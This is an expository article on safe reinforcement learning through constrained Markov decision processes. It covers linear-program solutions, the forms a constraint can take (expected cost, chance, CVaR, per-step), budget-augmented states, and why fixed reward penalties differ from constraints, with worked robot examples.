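# Safety as a hard constraint in deep reinforcement learning: constrained Markov decision processes and their early deep variants

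## Reinforcement learning with a separate safety cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that could harm themselves or people nearby, either while they learn or afterwards. To discourage harm, a designer can subtract a penalty for it from the reward, or can measure it with a second signal, the cost, and set a limit on that cost. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard way to express such a limit mathematically. Operations researchers developed its theory for small, fully known problems from about 1970 onwards, and machine-learning researchers have adapted it to neural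 networks since about 2017.

### A robot rewarded for running in a circle

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant", on a simple task. The ant earns reward for running anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10, and it incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends outside a straight strip that passes through the circle's centre and extends 3 units to either side. About four-fifths of the circle lies outside the strip, so the ant cannot run full laps and stay safe. There are no walls, so only the cost signal marks the strip's edges.

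The *state* is the information that describes the situation at one moment, for the ant a list of 32 numbers that includes its position and velocity. The *action* is what the agent does next, here eight numbers that drive the legs. A *transition function* $P(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The process is a *Markov* process because the next state depends on the current state and action alone, and on nothing earlier. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. For the ant, with position $(x,y)$ and velocity $v$, it is

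$$R = \frac{v\cdot(-y,\,x)}{1+\left|\,\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-10\,\right|}.$$

The numerator grows with speed in the anticlockwise direction. The denominator grows with distance from the circle, so running one unit away from it roughly halves the reward. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. It is *stationary* if the rule stays the same from step to step. When the agent follows a policy it produces a run, and the *return* of the run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

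$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t, \qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

Achiam and colleagues set the *discount factor* $\gamma$ at 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Returns vary by chance between runs, so a policy's performance $J(\pi)$ is its expected return.

Learning algorithms also need to know which particular actions helped. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows the policy. Their difference,

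$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

is the *advantage*: how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Many algorithms consist, at bottom, of estimating advantages from recorded runs and making the actions with high advantage more probable.

### The constrained problem

A CMDP adds to the MDP one or more cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. A cost function has the same form as a reward function. The discounted sum of costs over one run is the *cost return*, and its expectation is the policy's *expected cost*:

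$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,C_{i,0}+\gamma\,C_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,C_{i,2}+\cdots\big],$$

where $C_{i,t}$ is the $i$-th cost at step $t$.

A policy is *feasible* if it meets every limit. Writing $\Pi$ for the set of all stationary policies, the feasible set and the problem to solve are

$$\Pi_C=\{\pi\in\Pi : J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i \text{ for all } i\}, \qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C} J(\pi).$$

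The ant has a single cost, which Achiam and colleagues limited to 10. An agent that always stayed outside the strip would accumulate a discounted cost of $1/(1-0.995)=200$, so the limit is 5 per cent of that maximum. The ant can stay outside for about ten steps if it strays at the start of a run and nearly thirty if it strays 200 steps in, because later costs, like later rewards, are discounted more. The best route inside the strip runs up one edge and down the other. When the researchers trained the same robots without enforcing the limit, the robots exceeded it.

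The definition doesn't specify how much reward makes up for a given cost, so the designer only has to state how much time outside the strip is tolerable. With a penalty, the designer would have to decide how much running makes up for each step outside. Tasks are often easier to describe with a constraint. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives two examples: software for a self-driving car, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and a government that wants to slow an epidemic without stopping the economy. However, the limit in this standard form applies to an average over runs, so a single run may exceed it, though stricter forms of constraint exist.

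Costs have values and advantages, defined as for rewards but with $C_i$ in place of $R$. When the ant is at the edge of the strip and the circle curves outside it, a step outwards may have both a positive reward advantage and a positive cost advantage. The positive cost advantage means that the step leads to a higher expected cost than the policy's average from that state. Most of the deep methods use estimates of these values or advantages.

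### Safety during training and safety afterwards

The problem above is to end up with one good policy. It sets no condition on how the agent finds that policy, and the search is itself dangerous because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product on the factory floor. Some of the movements it tries could break the arm or the plant, or injure someone working nearby. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every action is to some degree an experiment as long as the agent is unsure how its surroundings respond.

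Two requirements therefore need separating. Safety at deployment concerns the finished policy. It is enough for a robot that learns in a simulator, where a fall costs nothing, and then works with its policy frozen, provided the simulator resembles the world closely enough. Safety during training concerns every policy the agent tries along the way. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state it as

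$$J_C(\pi_n)\le d \quad\text{for every episode } n,$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent runs in the $n$-th episode of real experience. Performance gets no such treatment: an agent may earn little reward while it learns, but it may not be unsafe while it learns. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build both requirements into their definition of the field.

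Many algorithms for CMDPs provide safety only at deployment. Vignola and colleagues write that these methods respect the limit once they have converged but may break it before then, and they include the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues among them. Achiam and colleagues had presented it as the first general-purpose method guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at every iteration, and Wendl and colleagues group it with methods that aim to keep every intermediate policy feasible. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the guarantee applies to an idealised update, and Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors in the practical algorithm can produce a policy that breaks the limit.

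A more basic obstacle to safety during training is that the agent has no data in the first episode. If nothing is known about its surroundings, nobody can certify any policy as safe, even standing still, so some knowledge has to come from outside. Vignola and colleagues assume a set of possible dynamics that contains the true one, and at least one policy whose expected cost stays below the limit by some margin under every member of the set. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious starting policy, which could come from a simulator or from old recordings. The usefulness of a safe-training guarantee depends on how plausible its assumption is.

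Caution is not sufficient either. An ant that never moves from the middle of its strip has an expected cost of zero in every episode, but it will never learn to run. To improve, it has to gather information about states it is unsure of while keeping within the limit. Researchers call this problem *safe exploration*.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

If the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities known, no exploration is necessary. One can compute the best feasible policy exactly.

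At first sight the problem looks awkward. The return is a complicated function of the policy, because changing what the agent does in one state changes how often it reaches all the others. The way round this is to describe a policy by the visits it produces. The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$x_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent, following $\pi$, is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The measure gives the discounted share of its time that the agent spends on each such pair. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Let $r(s,a)$ and $c_i(s,a)$ be the expected immediate reward and cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

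$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_{C_i}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,c_i(s,a).$$

Return and expected cost are both weighted sums of the occupancies with fixed weights, so they are linear in $x$, although neither is linear in the action probabilities $\pi(a|s)$. For the ant, the cost is 1 outside the strip and 0 inside, so by the second formula a limit of 10 at $\gamma=0.995$ means that the occupancies of all the outside states may sum to at most $10\times0.005=0.05$.

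Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, which gives one balance equation for each state. These equations turn out to be the only further condition. The problem of finding the best feasible policy becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m,\\
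& \sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.
\end{aligned}
$$

On the left of the balance equation stands the total share of time in state $s$. On the right stand the share due to starting there and the share due to arriving from other states. (Kushwaha and colleagues print the program without the factor $(1-\gamma)$ on the limits. Since they also scale $x$ to sum to 1, the factor belongs there.)

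This is a linear program: a linear objective under linear constraints, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently at moderate sizes. It has one variable for each state-action pair. Once a solver has found the best $x$, the policy follows by division,

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')},$$

and in states with zero occupancy any action will do, since the agent never gets there. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, describes the step as a change of viewpoint, from a process that unfolds in time to a static problem over a convex set of measures.

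An ordinary finite MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. In a CMDP, however, the best policy may have to choose between actions at random, and it generally depends on the starting distribution $\mu$. A stationary policy is still enough, since the agent gains nothing by remembering its past.

An optimal policy needs only a little randomness, because the linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. A corner has no more positive entries than there are constraints, so with $N$ states, all of them visited, and $m$ cost limits, it has at most $N+m$. Each state needs at least one positive entry, which leaves at most $m$ for extra actions. A small robot problem with one cost limit therefore needs to mix two actions in at most one state. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves the same bound on extra actions for problems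 with countably infinite states.

An engineer may still dislike a controller that acts randomly, since its behavior is harder to reproduce and to explain after an accident. But ruling out randomness makes the computation harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient method. The proof turns a graph's vertices into states and its edges into actions, then sets two limits that only a closed tour through every vertex can satisfy. Deciding whether a graph has such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem.

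### Origins, and the limits of linear programming

Constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) were studied before they were used for safety. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the linear programs for ordinary MDPs to three papers of 1960, by d'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne. He takes chapter 7 of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* as the starting point for problems with added constraints. His example is a warehouse that minimises its total costs while keeping shortages below a given number. Safe-learning papers more often cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with introducing the CMDP, but Kallenberg's account places its origin about three decades earlier. Altman contributed a unified theory that covered infinite as well as finite state spaces. According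 to its publisher, Routledge, the book treats a single controller that optimises one objective under limits on others, with objectives such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The same mathematics applies when the limit is on danger instead of delay.

The linear program itself cannot be applied to the ant. Dividing each of the ant's 32 state coordinates into just ten levels would give $10^{32}$ states, and the program needs at least one variable for each. It also needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. Its solution is a table of action probabilities for each state, whereas the ant's policy is a neural network with a few thousand parameters that computes actions from the 32 coordinates. Adjusting one parameter changes the behaviour in many states at once, and neither the return nor the expected cost is linear in the parameters.

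Deep methods therefore search by running the current policy, using the recorded runs to estimate how a small change in its parameters would affect return and cost, making the change, and running the new policy. The cost limit makes each step harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because checking whether a proposed policy is feasible requires knowing its expected cost, and the only available data come from the policy it would replace.

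## What a safety constraint can require

Engineers often call a safety constraint "hard" to mean either that no amount of reward makes up for breaking it or that no run ever breaks it. A standard CMDP is hard only in the first sense, because its limit applies to an average over runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses "hard constraint" for a bound on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, which allows some runs to exceed it.

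### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose the limit is 25 and later costs are not discounted. Policy A has a cost return of exactly 25 in every run. Policy B has a cost return of 0 in 99 per cent of runs and 2,500 in the remaining 1 per cent. A limit on expected cost permits both, because B's expected cost is also $0.01\times2500=25$. The difference may not matter to a robot's owner if the cost measures brake wear, but it matters a great deal if 2,500 stands for a crash that destroys the robot.

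Write $Z$ for the cost return of one run. A *chance constraint* limits how often a run may exceed a budget $d$:

$$\Pr(Z>d)\le\delta.$$

B exceeds 25 in 1 per cent of runs, so $\delta=0.05$ permits it and $\delta=0.005$ rules it out. The same constraint can also be written with the *value at risk*, the smallest number that the cost return stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z:\Pr(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\}.$$

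The constraint $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\le d$ is the chance constraint with $\delta=1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.95$ the value at risk is 25 for A and 0 for B, so B looks safer by this measure. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that value at risk does not depend on how bad the worst runs are. If B's bad runs had a cost of 2.5 million instead of 2,500, its value at risk would still be 0. They consider the measure most useful where there is a well-defined failure, such as a collision.

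The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst runs. At $\alpha=0.95$ it averages the worst 5 per cent. For B these are the 1 per cent of runs that cost 2,500 and another 4 per cent that cost nothing, with a mean of 500. For A the mean is 25. The general definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,0)\big]\Big\},$$

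and the value at risk is a minimising $\nu$. For B, $\nu=0$ gives $25/0.05=500$, as before. A limit of 25 on CVaR rules out B at every $\alpha$ above zero, because the costly runs always fall among the worst ones. Conventions differ between papers, however. Chow and colleagues' formula uses $\alpha=0.95$ for the worst 5 per cent, whereas Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write $\alpha=0.1$ for the worst 10 per cent. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use the name for a different quantity, the expected excess over the limit, which is 24.75 for B and 0 for A.

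A stricter constraint requires $\Pr(Z\le d)=1$, so that the budget holds in every run apart from events of probability zero. A meets this constraint, but B does not. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also require the running total to stay within the budget at every moment. If costs are never negative, this requirement adds nothing, because the total never falls. It matters when the total can fall, as when a car refuels, because the car must not run out of fuel before it reaches the petrol station.

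The last form requires $c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi$ at every step. Whether A and B comply depends on how their costs are spread over a run. Suppose runs last 1,000 steps and A's cost comes one unit at a time. A per-step limit of 1 permits A but rules out B, because B's bad runs total 2,500 and so must include a step with a cost of at least 2.5. If runs lasted 2,500 steps, B could comply by incurring a cost of 1 at every step of its bad runs. A per-step limit therefore suits quantities such as speed or temperature, where the danger depends on the worst moment rather than the total.

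| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | permitted | permitted |
| At most 5% of runs above 25 | permitted | permitted |
| At most 0.5% of runs above 25 | permitted | ruled out |
| Mean of the worst 5% of runs at most 25 | permitted | ruled out |
| Every run at most 25 | permitted | ruled out |
| Every step at most 1, in runs of 1,000 steps | permitted if its costs come one unit at a time | ruled out |

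B is an extreme case, but trained policies can resemble it. Tetteh and Fleming ran finished policies 100 times each on Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25. In one task, a simple robot drives to goals among hazards. Policies trained for it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues, had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139. Their return was also low, at 2.9, compared with about 25 for three methods whose average cost exceeded the limit.

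Averages can also hide differences between starting positions. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum in which only the starting position was random. Agents trained with CPO, or with a method that adjusts a penalty weight during training, learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to keep cost low from others. The average cost met the limit, but the cost of individual runs varied widely.

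### Which limits imply which

If costs cannot be negative and the limit $d$ is the same throughout, a budget that holds in every run is the strictest of the whole-run forms. It implies that the worst 5 per cent of runs average at most $d$. This CVaR limit implies that expected cost is at most $d$, because the mean of all runs cannot exceed the mean of the worst ones. It also implies that at most 5 per cent of runs exceed $d$, because the value at risk is never above the CVaR. A limit on expected cost and a chance constraint do not imply each other. B meets the limit on expected cost but breaks a chance constraint of 0.5 per cent. If B's bad runs cost 2.5 million, it would meet a chance constraint of 1 per cent, but its expected cost would be 25,000.

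A limit on expected cost gives some protection against bad runs. By Markov's inequality, $\Pr(Z\ge z)\le\mathbb{E}[Z]/z$ for any non-negative cost, so with a limit of 25 at most 1 per cent of runs can reach 2,500. B is as bad as this bound allows. A designer could try to enforce a chance constraint by lowering the limit on expected cost, but this can also exclude policies that satisfy the chance constraint. To guarantee in this way that at most 1 per cent of runs reach 25, the limit would have to be 0.25, which rules out a policy that costs 20 in every run and so never reaches 25. McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy found by lowering the limit can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large amount.

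When the limit is zero, the differences disappear, because a non-negative cost with a mean of zero is zero with probability one. "Never enter this area" can therefore be written as a limit of zero on expected cost.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven forms of constraint. They say that one can be *transformed* into another if both allow exactly the same policies. A *conservative approximation* allows only some of the policies that the original allows. For example, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is difficult to constrain directly because it depends on the whole run. This probability is never greater than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so limiting that number to 0.01 guarantees a probability of at most 1 per cent. The limit can also exclude policies that already meet the 1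 per cent target. If a robot enters an unsafe area in 0.5 per cent of runs and then stays there for 100 steps, the expected number is 0.5, fifty times the limit.

A budget for a whole run can also become a limit on each step. The total stays within 25 exactly when each new cost is no larger than what is left of the 25. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, build their "generalised safe exploration" problem on this fact. It requires

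$$c(s_t,a_t)\le b_t\quad\text{with probability one, at every step } t,$$

where the threshold $b_t$ may change from step to step and the agent learns it only when the step arrives. A constant $b_t$ gives the ordinary per-step limit, and setting $b_t$ to the remaining budget gives the whole-run budget.

Both papers claim further transformations that are weaker than they look. The 2024 survey rewrites a limit on expected cost as a limit on the expected cost of each step, with the expected remaining budget as the threshold. That threshold depends on the policy being judged, so a designer cannot write it down in advance. The 2023 paper converts a limit on expected visits to unsafe states into its probability-one form by defining a cost that depends on the policy, whereas an ordinary cost function depends only on the state and the action. The same paper puts expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints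 outside its formulation. Limits on expected visits should also be outside it, since the survey treats them as a special case of limits on expected cost.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

To earn as much as possible while staying within a budget in every run, an agent may need to keep track of how much of the budget is left. Suppose a task has two steps and a budget of 1. At each step the agent can wait, which earns nothing and costs nothing, or go, which earns 1 and costs either 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent with no record of past costs can go only once, for a return of 1, because going twice would cost 2 in a quarter of runs. An agent that keeps a record can go at the first step, and go again if the first cost was 0, for an expected return of 1.5. An ordinary policy $\pi(a|s)$ cannot do this, because the state $s$ does not include the cost so far.

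Sootla and colleagues solve the problem by adding the remaining budget to the state. Their method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), starts each run with $b_0=d$ and updates the budget after every step:

$$b_{t+1}=\frac{b_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, $\gamma=1$ and this is plain subtraction. With discounting, the division makes an unused budget grow over time, so the ant can take more steps outside its strip later in a run. The new budget depends only on the old budget, the state and the action, so the pair $(s,b)$ has the Markov property.

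The constraint can now become part of the reward. While the remaining budget is zero or more, the agent receives its usual reward. Once the budget is negative, it receives $-n$ at every step. (Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost, so their penalty is $+n$.) The result is an ordinary MDP, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on it. If $n$ is infinite, any positive probability of exceeding the budget makes the expected return $-\infty$, so an optimal policy with a finite return stays within the budget with probability one. If $n$ is finite, an optimal policy may still exceed the budget. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows.

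Jiang and colleagues calculate how large a similar penalty must be. In their version, a run that exceeds the budget loses $\lambda$ times its total cost. Let $R^*$ be the best expected return without any limit and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the best return of a policy that never overspends. The best policy under the penalty scores at least $R_{\text{safe}}$, because a policy that never overspends pays no penalty. Since its return before penalties is at most $R^*$, its expected penalty is at most $R^*-R_{\text{safe}}$. Each run that overspends loses more than $\lambda d$, so

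$$\Pr(Z>d)\le\frac{R^*-R_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda d}.$$

A designer who wants at most 1 per cent of runs to go over budget can therefore set $\lambda=100\,(R^*-R_{\text{safe}})/d$. This requires estimates of both returns and the existence of a policy that never goes over budget.

The enlarged state also helps with the other forms of constraint. Suppose the agent incurs a special cost of 1 when its total cost first exceeds the budget, and none otherwise. The expected special cost then equals the probability of exceeding the budget, so a chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on expected cost. Chow and colleagues use a similar enlarged state for both chance and CVaR constraints, although estimating either from samples is difficult when bad runs are rare.

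Sootla and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum that the agent had to swing upright, with a budget of 30. They trained each algorithm five times and ran every policy 100 times. Three standard algorithms with the remaining budget added to the state never exceeded the limit, while CPO and the methods with an adjustable penalty weight exceeded it in some runs. A hundred runs within budget do not prove that a policy is safe with probability one, since B would pass the same test about 37 per cent of the time. But adding the budget to the state clearly affected behaviour. On the double pendulum, agents that had the penalty but did not observe their remaining budget left much of it unused and performed worse at the task. The method also lets one policy serve many budgets, because the budget is the starting value of $b$.

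Each constraint adds a dimension to the state, so the agent may need more data. The penalty is also hard to set. Raising $n$ to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and more increased it again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. On more complex navigation tasks, a few runs still went over budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

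Requiring the budget to hold in every run also makes exact solutions harder to compute. The linear program handles expected-cost limits efficiently, but McMahan and Zhu show that the every-run problem is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. At each step the agent can take or leave an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. Finding the best policy then means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits the budget, which is the knapsack problem and is NP-hard. However, the best policy no longer needs to act at random. If a policy mixes two actions, both must respect the budget, so the agent can always take the better one. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, shows that approximate solutions can be computed efficiently for both chance constraints and every-run budgets if small violations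 are allowed and the number of constraints is fixed.

### Choosing between average and strict limits

A limit on expected cost suits quantities that add up over many runs and that later savings can offset, such as wear, energy use or delay. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that uses as little power as possible while keeping the average delay within a bound. Such limits are also convenient for learning, because a weighted sum of reward and cost has the same mathematical form as a reward, so existing algorithms can optimise it. Yu and colleagues caution that, in tasks that never end, a limit on discounted cost may not keep the long-run average within the corresponding bound.

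Averaging costs across runs is not justified when harm is irreversible. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a limit on expected cost lets a policy balance rare catastrophes against many safe runs. Sootla and colleagues make the same point using the example of an aircraft, where a 99 per cent chance of landing safely may not be enough.

A stricter limit may be impossible to meet, however. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, every flight has some chance of exceeding any given budget, so no policy meets the limit with probability one, though a chance constraint may still be achievable. With a per-step limit, an agent can also comply at every step and still reach a state where every action breaks the limit. The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues gives the example of a threshold of 0.1 in a state where every action has a cost of 0.5. They therefore assume an emergency stop that returns the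 agent to its starting state. They acknowledge that such a stop can be expensive in remote or hazardous places, but Mars is such a place, and they argue for strict limits by pointing to the safety of rovers there. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead works out which states remain safe for each level of remaining budget, so that the agent can avoid states that would be unsafe with the budget it has left.

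*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) separates limits on resources from limits on dangerous states. If doing nothing uses no resources and is always possible, an agent can stay within a resource budget by rejecting any action that would exceed it. This does not work for collisions or low blood sugar, because they depend on chance events after the action and doing nothing may be the dangerous choice.

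Even when a strict limit can be met, training may not find a useful policy that meets it. Tetteh and Fleming tested four kinds of stricter constraint on the navigation task described above, including one that added the remaining budget to the state. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. Results were much better for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. On three of four such tasks, their own method kept the average cost of the worst tenth within 25 in every training run, with high returns. Simpler variants of it also succeeded on the two tasks where they were tried. They suggest that a method can control the worst runs when it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. Such runs were common in the walking and running tasks, but made up no more than 7 per cent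 of runs in one of the navigation tasks. The experiments do not show whether the navigation tasks have no good policy within the limit or the algorithms failed to find one.

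## Why a constraint is not the same as a penalty

Instead of setting a limit $d$ on expected cost, a designer can subtract the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda\ge0$ chosen before training. The agent then receives $r-\lambda c$ at every step, and any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise

$$J(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi).$$

A fixed penalty is simple to program, and researchers still use it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one version, PPOCost, among the alternatives to its method. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

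Ramirez and colleagues make four claims. A limit lets the designer state a requirement in its own units, which a weight does not. A workable weight may take many training runs to find. For some problems, no fixed weight picks out the best feasible policy. Finally, outsiders can check a stated limit, whereas a team can weaken a requirement by lowering a weight and describe the change as tuning. The claims may not all apply to CMDPs, because the paper is about deep learning in general and its experiments use classifiers and a one-variable toy problem.

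### Limits and exchange rates

The ant's limit of 10 is measured in discounted steps outside the strip. With a penalty weight of 10, the agent should instead accept one more such step whenever it brings more than 10 extra units of reward. The weight is an exchange rate between reward and cost, so it depends on how the designer scaled them. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), agents had to explore as evenly as possible while avoiding holes. When the researchers reduced the cost assigned to a hole, they needed a larger weight to get similar behaviour.

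A designer can correct for a change of scale with simple arithmetic, but has more trouble knowing how closely reward and danger are linked in the task. If the strip were wider, a limit of 10 would still express the same tolerance for leaving it, but the penalty weight that produces an expected cost of 10 would probably change, and the designer would have to train the ant again to find out by how much. With several costs, the designer has to choose all the weights together.

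The advantage of limits is easy to overstate, because the designer still needs a way to set the number. A battery's capacity or a legal threshold can supply it, but Achiam and colleagues chose the ant's limit themselves. A designer who doesn't know what the robot can do may also choose a limit that no policy can meet. With a penalty, the agent always has something to optimise, even if the resulting behaviour is unacceptable.

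### The search for a workable weight

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO, their constrained method, with fixed penalties of weight 1, 5 and 50. On the circle task with the simulated ant, a weight of 1 produced ants that maximised reward but ran up massive costs. With a weight of 5, the ants kept their costs low but never learned to earn any reward. A designer who guessed the weight within a factor of five could therefore still end up with either failure, though three weights are too few to rule out a workable value between 1 and 5.

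Ramirez and colleagues show how much trial and error it can take to find a suitable penalty weight. They wanted a neural network in which at least half the parameters were zero, without removing so many that performance suffered needlessly. Starting from one penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, they repeatedly tried a value in between, and needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. In a second experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings of its step size. It reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent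 for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

The comparison slightly overstates the adaptive method's advantage. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might have found a good weight. They also concede that adaptive methods can oscillate or diverge, and that the remedies add their own settings. Still, for a robot that learns in the real world, searching for a fixed weight is unsafe as well as slow, because every weight that is too low produces a policy that breaks the limit, and someone has to run that policy to discover the violation.

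### Problems that no fixed weight solves

A task with two states shows that even an unlimited search can fail. In the example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or go right, which earns 1. On the right it can only stay, which also earns 1. The future is fully discounted ($\gamma=0$), so only the first step counts. Going from left to right has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. (The post expresses the same constraint as a second reward whose average may not be negative.)

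Let $q$ be the probability that the agent goes when it starts on the left. Its return is $0.2+0.8q$ and its expected cost is $0.8q$. The limit therefore allows $q$ up to 0.25, and because the return rises with $q$, the best feasible policy stays left with probability 0.75. With a penalty, the agent instead maximises

$$0.2+0.8q-\lambda\,(0.8q)=0.2+0.8q\,(1-\lambda).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, this rises with $q$, so the agent always goes. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it falls with $q$, so the agent never goes. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, it doesn't depend on $q$, so every policy ties.

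| | Chance of going from the left | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Weight exactly 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Weight above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Limit of 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A search over penalty weights would find one policy with four times the permitted cost and another with half the achievable return. The designer could combine them by using the first in a quarter of the runs and the second in the rest, but would have to calculate that proportion from the cost limit rather than the weight.

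*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions to monitor them, and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at its base. From the base it must move to one of the regions. From a region it can either stay there or return to the base. A robot that always chooses between its two options with equal probability spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is the most time at the base that the constraints allow.

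Now suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in the first region and $\lambda_2$ for each step in the second. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If either weight is above 1, it goes to the region with the higher weight and stays there, or to either region if the weights are equal. The correct policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, but then every step earns the same, so standing still in the first region forever is equally good.

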